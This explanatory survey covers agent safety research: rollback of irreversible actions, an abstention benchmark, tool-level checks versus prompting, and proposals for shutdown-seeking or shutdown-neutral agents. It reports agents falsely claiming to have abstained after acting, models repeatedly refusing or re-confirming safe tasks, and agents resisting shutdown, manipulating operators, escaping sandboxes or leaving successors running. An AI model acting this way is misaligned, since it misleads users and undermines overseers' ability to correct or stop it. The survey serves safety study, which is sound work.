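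Rolling back an agent without reversing its outside effects can lead it to repeat them. Suppose an agent pays a bill and then crashes, and its controlling program restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The money is gone, but the agent's history contains no payment, so the agent may pay again. To prevent this, the controlling program needs a record of outside effects that survives the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps such a record and uses it to restrict what the agent may retry.

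### Knowing when not to act

Because some effects are permanent, an agent sometimes does best to stop before acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability, called abstention. An agent abstains if it withholds the critical action and either refuses openly or asks for clarification. Stopping silently doesn't count, because the user can't tell that anything is wrong.

The test has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. For example, the request may leave out something the agent needs, a tool may fail, or two records may contradict each other. There are eight kinds of problem, five of which the agent can detect before it uses any tool. A language model judges the agent's final message in every case, and for tasks that involve changing something,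 a program also checks whether the agent took the critical action.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all from spring 2026 or earlier, in four agent harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o had the lowest score, 33.0%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

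Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at abstaining. Within a model, success on one task of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Models were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent, so models didn't always fail because they had missed the warning sign.

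In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then claimed to have held back, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. Some models did this more often, such as GPT-5.1, which did it in about one in ten such runs on tasks that involved changing something. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight.

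The flight example is a problem of order as well as judgement. Searching for a seat changes nothing and might reveal that the plan won't work, while cancelling gives up the traveller's fallback. The search is useful for the same reason as the news the repairer waited for before using her one-use tool. An agent that did all its checks first would avoid this failure even if it were no better at recognising contradictions.

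### The cost of refusals and approval requests

An agent that refused everything would avoid these mistakes, but nobody would use it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares two ways of making agents more careful: adding instructions to the prompt, and putting checks in the program that runs the tools, where the model can't ignore them. These checks look for missing information, try to confirm the current state of the system, and use a separate model to judge whether the user has approved the action.

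The evaluation included 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent should pause, and 24 safe ones, in which the user had supplied everything needed. Each table cell gives the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, followed by the percentage of safe ones it completed.

| Model | No added policy | Instructions in the prompt | Checks on the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
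| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With instructions in the prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, took the same test with no added policy. It failed to pause in more than a third of the hazardous scenarios and was too cautious to complete most of the safe ones. Prompting it to be more careful would therefore not have reliably protected PocketOS.

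The checks on the tools did best overall, though they made Llama complete fewer safe tasks. The results may not be as good elsewhere, because the scenarios contained exactly the three kinds of problem that the checks look for. There were also only 24 safe scenarios, so each one moves the score by about four points.

Approval requests also take people's time, and reversibility classes may not reduce the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and found that their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. In recordings with attacks, their rules would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 analysable cases, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came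 from treating web page visits as a way for data to leak, not from better judgement about which changes an agent could undo.

At 1.6 requests per run, someone who supervises 100 runs a day has to answer 160 requests, and may start approving them without reading. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that each request name the exact action and its consequences. A person is more likely to notice a mistake when asked "Delete the volume that holds the live database and all its backups?" than when asked "Are you sure?" Making more actions reversible also helps, because an agent doesn't need permission for a change it can safely undo.

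### Protecting the agent's own process, credentials and memory

The same safeguards apply when an agent's action could end its own run. But Waghmare and Sufi's second condition for exact restoration is that the agent can write the earlier state back by itself, and an agent that stops its own controlling program can't do this, however good the backup is. Stopping and restarting another program may be R1, but stopping the program that runs the agent is R3 at best. Their R3 class also includes changes to credentials and service availability.

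The rating therefore has to depend on the target of a command as well as the command. A check on the tools could compare the process an agent is about to stop with the one that runs the agent, and ask for approval if they match. This would catch the accidents in which agents kill the editors they run in. It should add few approval requests, since agents seldom have a good reason to stop their own host.

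If an agent deletes the key that gives it access to a server, it can't use that key to get a new one, so a person or a separate program should be able to issue a replacement. Keys that cover only the current task also limit the damage an agent can do while it has access, as a token restricted to domains would have done at PocketOS.

Zhai and colleagues assume that a controlling program can always return an agent's context to an earlier point by deleting what came later. That works only if the program still has the earlier text. If the agent has overwritten its notes, or the program has replaced a long history with a summary, deleting later text won't recover the original. An agent's memory therefore needs saved versions stored where the agent can't delete them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its data because both were in the same volume.

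Some changes can cut an agent off before it can undo them. For example, an agent that adjusts the network settings of the computer it works on might lose its connection. It could first schedule a separate program to restore the old settings after ten minutes, then make the change and cancel the program only if the connection still works, so that the computer recovers even if the agent is cut off.

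A supervising program can do the same for the agent's whole run by restarting it from the last checkpoint after a crash. It should restart the agent only after a crash, because restarting an agent that a person has deliberately stopped takes away that person's option to stop it.

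## Agents built to seek shutdown or to be neutral about it

An agent that protects its own options has a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown leaves it with none. The POWER theorem describes this as a tendency across many different goals. Teaching an agent to stay where it can recover may make the problem worse. A robot that has learned to avoid every state it can't leave could avoid being switched off for the same reason it avoids falling off a cliff.

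*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) argues that a solution requires an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Programs that only play board games easily meet the first two conditions, because they don't know that anyone could shut them down and couldn't stop it if they did. More capable agents may know they can be shut down and be able to prevent it. Thornley notes that some language models have already expressed a wish to avoid shutdown because it would keep them from achieving their goals. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents driven by curiosity avoided dying in video games because death returned them to the start, which had become too familiar to interest them.

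A designer could remove the conflict by giving the agent the goal of being shut down, or by training it to be neutral about how long it runs.

### Shutdown as the goal

An agent whose rewards are all negative will choose certain death whenever it can. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire, a mechanism that disables an AI system once it becomes dangerous. Designers of an ordinary tripwire have to specify a condition that the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way round it. A death-seeking agent would need no such condition, because it would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further.

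Such an agent could still do useful work in the meantime. If it loses 1 point for every idle step and 0.2 for every useful one, it will work until it has a way to shut itself down, then do so as soon as it can. But Martin and colleagues offer the idea tentatively, warning that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

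*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a fuller proposal. Its agent has shutdown as its only final goal and works in an "unfriendly environment", which keeps it from shutting down until it develops a dangerous ability. For example, developers who worry about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open the safe only when the agent completes its tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe itself and shut down. Developers who worry about the agent getting onto the internet could publish the shutdown procedure on a website.

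Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for this design. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A developer could define it as computing use below some threshold and train the agent by rewarding it for pressing a button. The same goal would suit any job, since each user could offer to shut the agent down in return for doing the job.

Training could still lead the agent to value pressing the button rather than the shutdown it causes. The agent would then have a reason to disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied might instill the goal of shutting down more deeply.

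The second benefit is that an agent that seeks shutdown can't do anything else once it succeeds. By contrast, an agent whose goal is to make at least 1,000 paperclips may be only 99.999% sure that it has reached its target, even after making a million, so it has a reason to make more and keep checking. A shutdown-seeking agent also can't keep running in the false belief that it has already shut down.

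However, if the agent thought that a failed attempt to shut down could leave it without another chance, it might first try to disable the people who could stop it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block the attempt to disable them, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable. People who noticed what the agent was doing could also let it shut down at once.

This reply is less convincing if the agent wants to stay off. An agent that seeks only a temporary shutdown may set up defences to protect itself while off, and Goldstein and Robinson think one that seeks permanent shutdown has less reason to do so. But somebody could switch it back on, and the agent might only be able to prevent that by disabling everyone capable of doing it. The risk depends partly on whether the agent would regard a restarted or modified version as itself.

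The third benefit is that shutdown acts as a tripwire. Developers can't watch for every dangerous ability in an agent they have released, but if it shuts itself down, they learn that it has found a way past the barriers. The design may give the agent an extra reason to acquire dangerous abilities, since it could use them to shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson respond that such abilities are useful for almost any goal, so other agents would have much the same reason to acquire them, and would do more with them than shut down.

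Goldstein and Robinson also list problems that their design doesn't solve. An agent with a different goal might imitate a shutdown-seeking one until its developers release it. And a true shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to change its goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

### Manipulating people into pressing the button

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of building agents that want to be shut down, because such an agent would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. For example, if a company wanted pictures of cute animals, the agent could produce disturbing pictures so that the company would turn it off. The manipulation might hurt people, or the company might turn the agent off so often that it would be useless.

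Goldstein and Robinson see this as a sign of a badly designed environment. The failure is fairly safe because it ends with the agent off, so the developers can then correct the design. One of their corrections is a slow shutdown. When an agent misbehaves, its operators cut its computing power to a level where it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown.

Suppose, for example, that being off is worth 1 to the agent, and each day of waiting reduces that value by 10%. A ten-day job that ends in shutdown is then worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Upsetting people until they press the shutdown button takes two days and is worth 0.81, so the agent will upset them. If misbehaviour instead leads to an extra 30 days at low power before shutdown, upsetting people is worth only about 0.03, and the agent does the job.

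A more patient agent would care less about the delay. If each day of waiting makes shutdown worth only 0.1% less to it, misbehaving is worth about 0.97 even with the extra 30 days. Doing the job is worth 0.99 if the agent is sure people will keep their promise to shut it down, but only 0.94 if it thinks there is a 5% chance they won't. In the second case, it would do better to misbehave. The operators also have to recognise the manipulation. If the agent persuades them that it has finished the job when it hasn't, they will shut it down quickly and so reward it for lying.

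Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development. Once the developers trusted their training process, they could use it to build agents for public use that had other goals. Those agents would have no reason to manipulate people into turning them off, but they would also lack the tripwire.

### A safety valve between two sandboxes

Conitzer compares his version of the design to the valve on a boiler, which opens at a certain pressure. The agent's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to help people if it can't shut down. Other safety methods can apply to the secondary goal, so the shutdown goal is an additional protection in case the agent turns out to be more capable than its developers expected.

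He places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any agent with a worrying ability can get out. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between the two. The agent communicates with people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

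Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. For internet access, the developers could set up a public website and tell the agent that a single visit will shut it down. For manipulation, they could set puzzles about what other people believe and want. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people the agent talks to, so that an agent capable of manipulation could solve them and leave the inner sandbox first.

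The agent might spend all its time looking for a way to get shut down and do no work. Conitzer thinks developers could avoid this by making it better for the agent to give up after a short while and turn to its task. Puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves would help.

He also gives an informal proof that developers who use this design will never create a dangerous agent. It describes each agent by a list of its abilities and makes four assumptions:

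1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some lower set is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous agent, the developers will test one whose abilities lie between those two levels.
3. That agent will leave the inner sandbox and press the switch immediately.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger agents.

Suppose an agent's hacking skill becomes dangerous at level 8 on some scale, and an agent can break out of the inner sandbox at level 5. If the developers plan to test agents at levels 4, 6 and 9 in turn, the level 6 agent shuts itself down and they never build the level 9 agent. If they go straight from level 4 to level 9, they get no warning.

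The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the proof is mainly useful for showing what could go wrong. The developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability, avoid sudden jumps, train the right goal and respond to the warning. Conitzer suggests that the valve could still help if they overlooked one danger, because the agent might first develop a different ability that opened the inner sandbox.

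### Harmful exits and successors

An agent whose only goal is to be shut down may not care what else it destroys. Conitzer gives the extreme example of an agent that blows up the world to shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent's view of personal identity could make this more likely. An agent that regards every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy everything that could hold a copy.

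Conitzer's main reply is to make the safe way to shut down the easiest, since an agent with an off switch within reach has little reason to look for a bomb. He also recommends a more specific goal, which is to shut down by pressing the switch. An agent that only wanted to press the switch might disconnect it first, and one that only wanted to be off could use any method. The agent should also shut down quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible. Penalties for side effects could help, though they raise the problem of which baseline to measure those effects against.

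An agent could also leave other systems running after it shuts down. It might build a second machine to make sure its shutdown worked, or to help with the task it must finish to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent designing a helper faces the same problem as people designing an agent, because the helper might learn the wrong goal. The agent would therefore want a safe helper, and might make it shutdown-seeking too.

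That reply applies best to helpers that run while the original is still waiting to shut down, since a badly designed helper could interfere with the shutdown. The original has much less reason to care what a helper does after the shutdown, so an agent that seeks only its own shutdown could leave a dangerous machine behind and lose nothing by its own standards. If it makes many variants of itself, the ones that stay on will be those that lack the shutdown goal.

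Conitzer describes a stranger reason for an agent to act in the world before it shuts down. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should help similar agents shut down, because its helping them is evidence that they would help it. Giving the agent the goal of shutting down without help from other AI systems might remove this incentive. He admits that the example may seem fanciful, but notes that the design is meant for agents whose reasoning people may not be able to predict.

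### Dependence and repeated restarts

An agent may stay in the inner sandbox for years while people come to rely on it. If it then finds a way out, they lose it without warning. They could go back to an earlier, less capable version, but that may not help if the way out came from a change in the world. If someone publishes a method for breaking the lock on the safe, for instance, the earlier version can use it too. This is another reason to prefer puzzles that the agent solves immediately or not at all.

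Developers may also respond to a shutdown by making the next one harder. Goldstein and Robinson count the chance to try again as an advantage of the design, since developers learn from each shutdown where the environment is weak. But Conitzer worries that the first shutdown achieves nothing if developers immediately restart the agent behind a stronger barrier, and that competition may push them to do this repeatedly. If each restart carries a 5% chance that the agent will become dangerous without being able to reach its off switch, the chance of this happening at least once in ten restarts is about 40%.

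The two views are compatible if the developers study each shutdown before they continue. Conitzer accepts that restarting may be reasonable after such a study, though he expects an ability nobody anticipated would eventually cause trouble. He adds that any safety method that relies on stopping a worrying system has the same weakness.

### Staying on to keep approaching shutdown

A shutdown goal could even give an agent a reason to keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies agents that are rewarded for steps toward what people want as if those steps were goals in themselves. This can happen when an agent learns its rewards from people's choices, because the same choice can have different motives. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy.

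Their main example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state, where each attempt to get back to the stepping stone has a small chance of success, say 1%. An agent that always moves on from the stepping stone to the goal averages about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 1 instead of −1, because people value it as a route to the goal. Staying on the stepping stone for ever then earns 1 per step in learned reward, while moving on earns about 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

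Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to shutdown in a short informal argument. If people want the agent to shut down, they will also approve of steps towards shutdown, and the agent may learn to value those steps for their own sake. Suppose it gets 1 point for shutting down and, by mistake, 0.05 for every step it spends beside the button. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying beside the button forever is worth 5 points, more than the 1 point for shutting down, so the agent never presses the button.

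They don't test this on an agent with an off switch. The closest evidence they cite comes from a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key that would complete the level and end the game. Its learned reward gave it credit for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

A designer who writes the rewards by hand can avoid the mistake by rewarding only the shutdown itself, or by using a known method of rewarding progress that doesn't change which policies are best. Penalizing each step of running would also help. If the agent loses 1 point for every step it runs, it is still better off pressing the button despite a mistaken bonus of 0.05. These methods don't fully solve the problem for an agent that learns its rewards from people, because the designer may not know what it has learned.

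An agent may also delay shutdown because of how it ranks its instructions. Conitzer gives the example of an agent trained to always complete every objective it receives. If it were told to shut down quickly and, failing that, to help people, it might put off shutting down until it had helped people as much as it could.

### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

The other approach is to remove the agent's preference about shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried combining an ordinary goal with a shutdown goal and adjusting their weights so that the agent would be indifferent to whether anyone pressed its shutdown button. They also identified several ways such an agent could fail to stay under control. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that developers could train an agent to hold the exact balance required.

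Thornley proves three theorems that explain why the problem is so hard. The first shows how a preference about being shut down can lead a robot to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose the robot thinks people will press the button with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it blocks their way and 0.9 if it provokes them. If it prefers to keep running, it will block them, and if it prefers to be off, it will provoke them. The theorem assumes that the robot thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and that interfering uses no resources.

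According to the second theorem, an agent that can compare all its options will rarely be neutral between a short trajectory and a long one. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in trajectories of the same length. If it is neutral between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 4 in a long one, it must prefer 5 in a long one to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be neutral between each short trajectory and at most one long one, which means at most six of the 36 possible pairs.

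*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls the point of exact balance a "knife edge". One extra fact in the long trajectory gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and one in the short trajectory gives it a reason to seek shutdown. A designer who achieved perfect balance would lose it as soon as the agent's prospects changed.

The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to control the button. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes only a little patience. Suppose also that, after finding 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or runs for one more step and finds nothing. It must then prefer finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down. The agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent the shutdown. With other preferences,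 an agent might make a similar sacrifice to cause a shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

The theorems show that an agent which leaves its off switch alone must violate at least one of their conditions, not that every useful agent will try to control the switch. A designer can therefore go through the conditions and consider which one to give up. An impatient agent would sacrifice less to control the switch, but it would also be worse at most jobs.

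Developers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block people's way to the button might still mislead them about its behaviour, make threats or build a decoy button. Developers can't currently tell whether the agent has learned a general dislike of interference or a separate dislike of each trick they punished. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from interfering when it sees an unusually large opportunity.

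### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's own solution gives up the assumption that the agent can rank any two options. He calls the condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, and it has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

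He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

Suppose a robot chooses at random between moving 5 crates before a shutdown at noon and moving 8 before a shutdown at six. If the number it could move by six rises to 9, an ordinary robot that had been exactly indifferent would choose the later shutdown. A robot that satisfies POST would still choose at random, even if the number rose to 900, so a larger payoff doesn't make it prefer the later shutdown. But if both options end at six, it always picks 9 crates over 8, which makes it useful.

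No single score for each option can represent these preferences, because 8 crates and 9 crates would both need the same score as the 5 crates. Thornley replies that people often have such preferences. Someone may be undecided between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still be undecided if the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Another objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might notice this and fill the gaps itself, perhaps with a preference for staying switched on. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's later choices then depend on the past, but a designer only needs the agent to behave this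 way, whether or not it is rational.

### Rewarding an agent for varying its choice

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. If an agent can see exactly what state it is in, at least one optimal policy involves no randomness. Thornley's method therefore hides some information from the agent and gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. This reward is called DREST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

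In a simplified example, an agent chooses twice between a short trajectory and a long one, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. Each trajectory it chooses is worth 1 point if the agent does as well as it can in the time available, but the second one it chooses is worth only half a point if it is the same length as the first.

| Chance of choosing the short trajectory each time | Average total reward |
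|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.75 |
| 0% | 1.50 |

Alternating would earn 2 points, but the agent can't do that reliably without remembering its first choice, so its best strategy is to choose each option with equal probability. Within each trajectory, it still earns more by doing the job well. If it collected only half of what was available each time, its average would fall from 1.75 to 0.875.

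In this example, the agent gets the maximum score for doing as well as possible in a trajectory of either length. If long trajectories scored higher because the agent had more time to work, it would tend to choose them.

Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and his coauthors tested it on simple reinforcement-learning agents. He argues that this kind of training should also be easier than teaching an agent never to resist shutdown, because trainers can check the length of a trajectory without judging what people want. They would need that judgement to decide whether an action counts as resistance, since an agent might delay shutdown by satisfying its user, which is its job, or by manipulating the user, which is not.

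### From choosing at random to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short trajectories wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent outside a training environment doesn't choose between trajectories of guaranteed length. Whatever it does, it may run for a short or long time, and its actions only change the probabilities. He calls two such gambles "same-length" if exactly the same lengths are possible under both, and an agent that satisfies POST can prefer one to the other.

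Thornley adds a condition that he expects competent agents to meet. An agent that doesn't care which of several outcomes it gets won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee may have no preference between two identical cups. Bribing the barista to hand over the one on the right would waste its user's money, so ordinary training should discourage the bribe. Likewise, an agent that doesn't care how long it runs won't give anything up to change its chances of running longer, which Thornley calls neutrality.

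He illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to reach a second step.

| Choice | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
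| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for each length of time it might run. If it runs for one step, it makes 1 paperclip by allowing shutdown and 0 by resisting. If it runs for two steps, it makes 3 by allowing shutdown and 2 by resisting. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both cases, so the agent always allows it, even though nobody wanted the agent to care about paperclips.

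For a person, this way of reasoning can be a mistake. Suppose a stranger asks a driver for $10 to protect her parked car. Whether she returns to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, she would rather not have paid. But paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, so she should pay. Thornley replies that the driver prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, while the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one.

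The argument holds only if the agent loses something by resisting. In the example, resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer, whichever length it gets. If it could disable the button without losing anything, neutrality alone wouldn't give it a reason not to. Most forms of resistance would use some time or energy, but a designer would have to check this for the agent in question. An agent might, for instance, make itself harder to shut down as a side effect of something it was doing anyway.

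### What a neutral agent may neglect

The same indifference can make an agent careless with its own survival. Thornley compares a neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does can affect her chance of dying at any moment. She would see no point in looking before crossing the road.

Suppose a robot can hurry, moving 10 crates an hour with a 50% chance of wrecking itself each hour, or take care, moving 9 an hour with a 1% chance. If being wrecked counts as the end of a trajectory, a neutral robot will hurry, because for any number of hours it lasts, it moves more crates by hurrying. It will last two hours on average and move about 20 crates, whereas by taking care it would last 100 hours on average and move about 900.

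A designer could avoid this by treating a wreck differently from a shutdown. If the trajectory continued after a wreck with no more crates moved, the robot would compare a full day's work with a day in which it moved nothing after ten in the morning, and it would take care to avoid a wreck. The robot would then need to tell the two apart, because if it mistook an emergency stop for an accident, it would have a reason to avoid the stop.

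A neutral agent could also learn to resist shutdown after its original training. A company might train it further on long jobs in which it gets more reward by staying on. If that training let the agent see its situation clearly and had no penalty for repeatedly choosing the same run length, the agent could learn to always choose the longer run. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the penalty in all later training and test the agent again afterwards.

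Neutrality also doesn't improve what the agent does while it is running. The paperclip maker will keep turning useful things into paperclips until somebody notices and presses the button. Thornley therefore calls his proposal a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. A shutdown-seeking agent is meant to switch itself off when it becomes dangerous, whereas a neutral one relies on people to recognise the danger in time.
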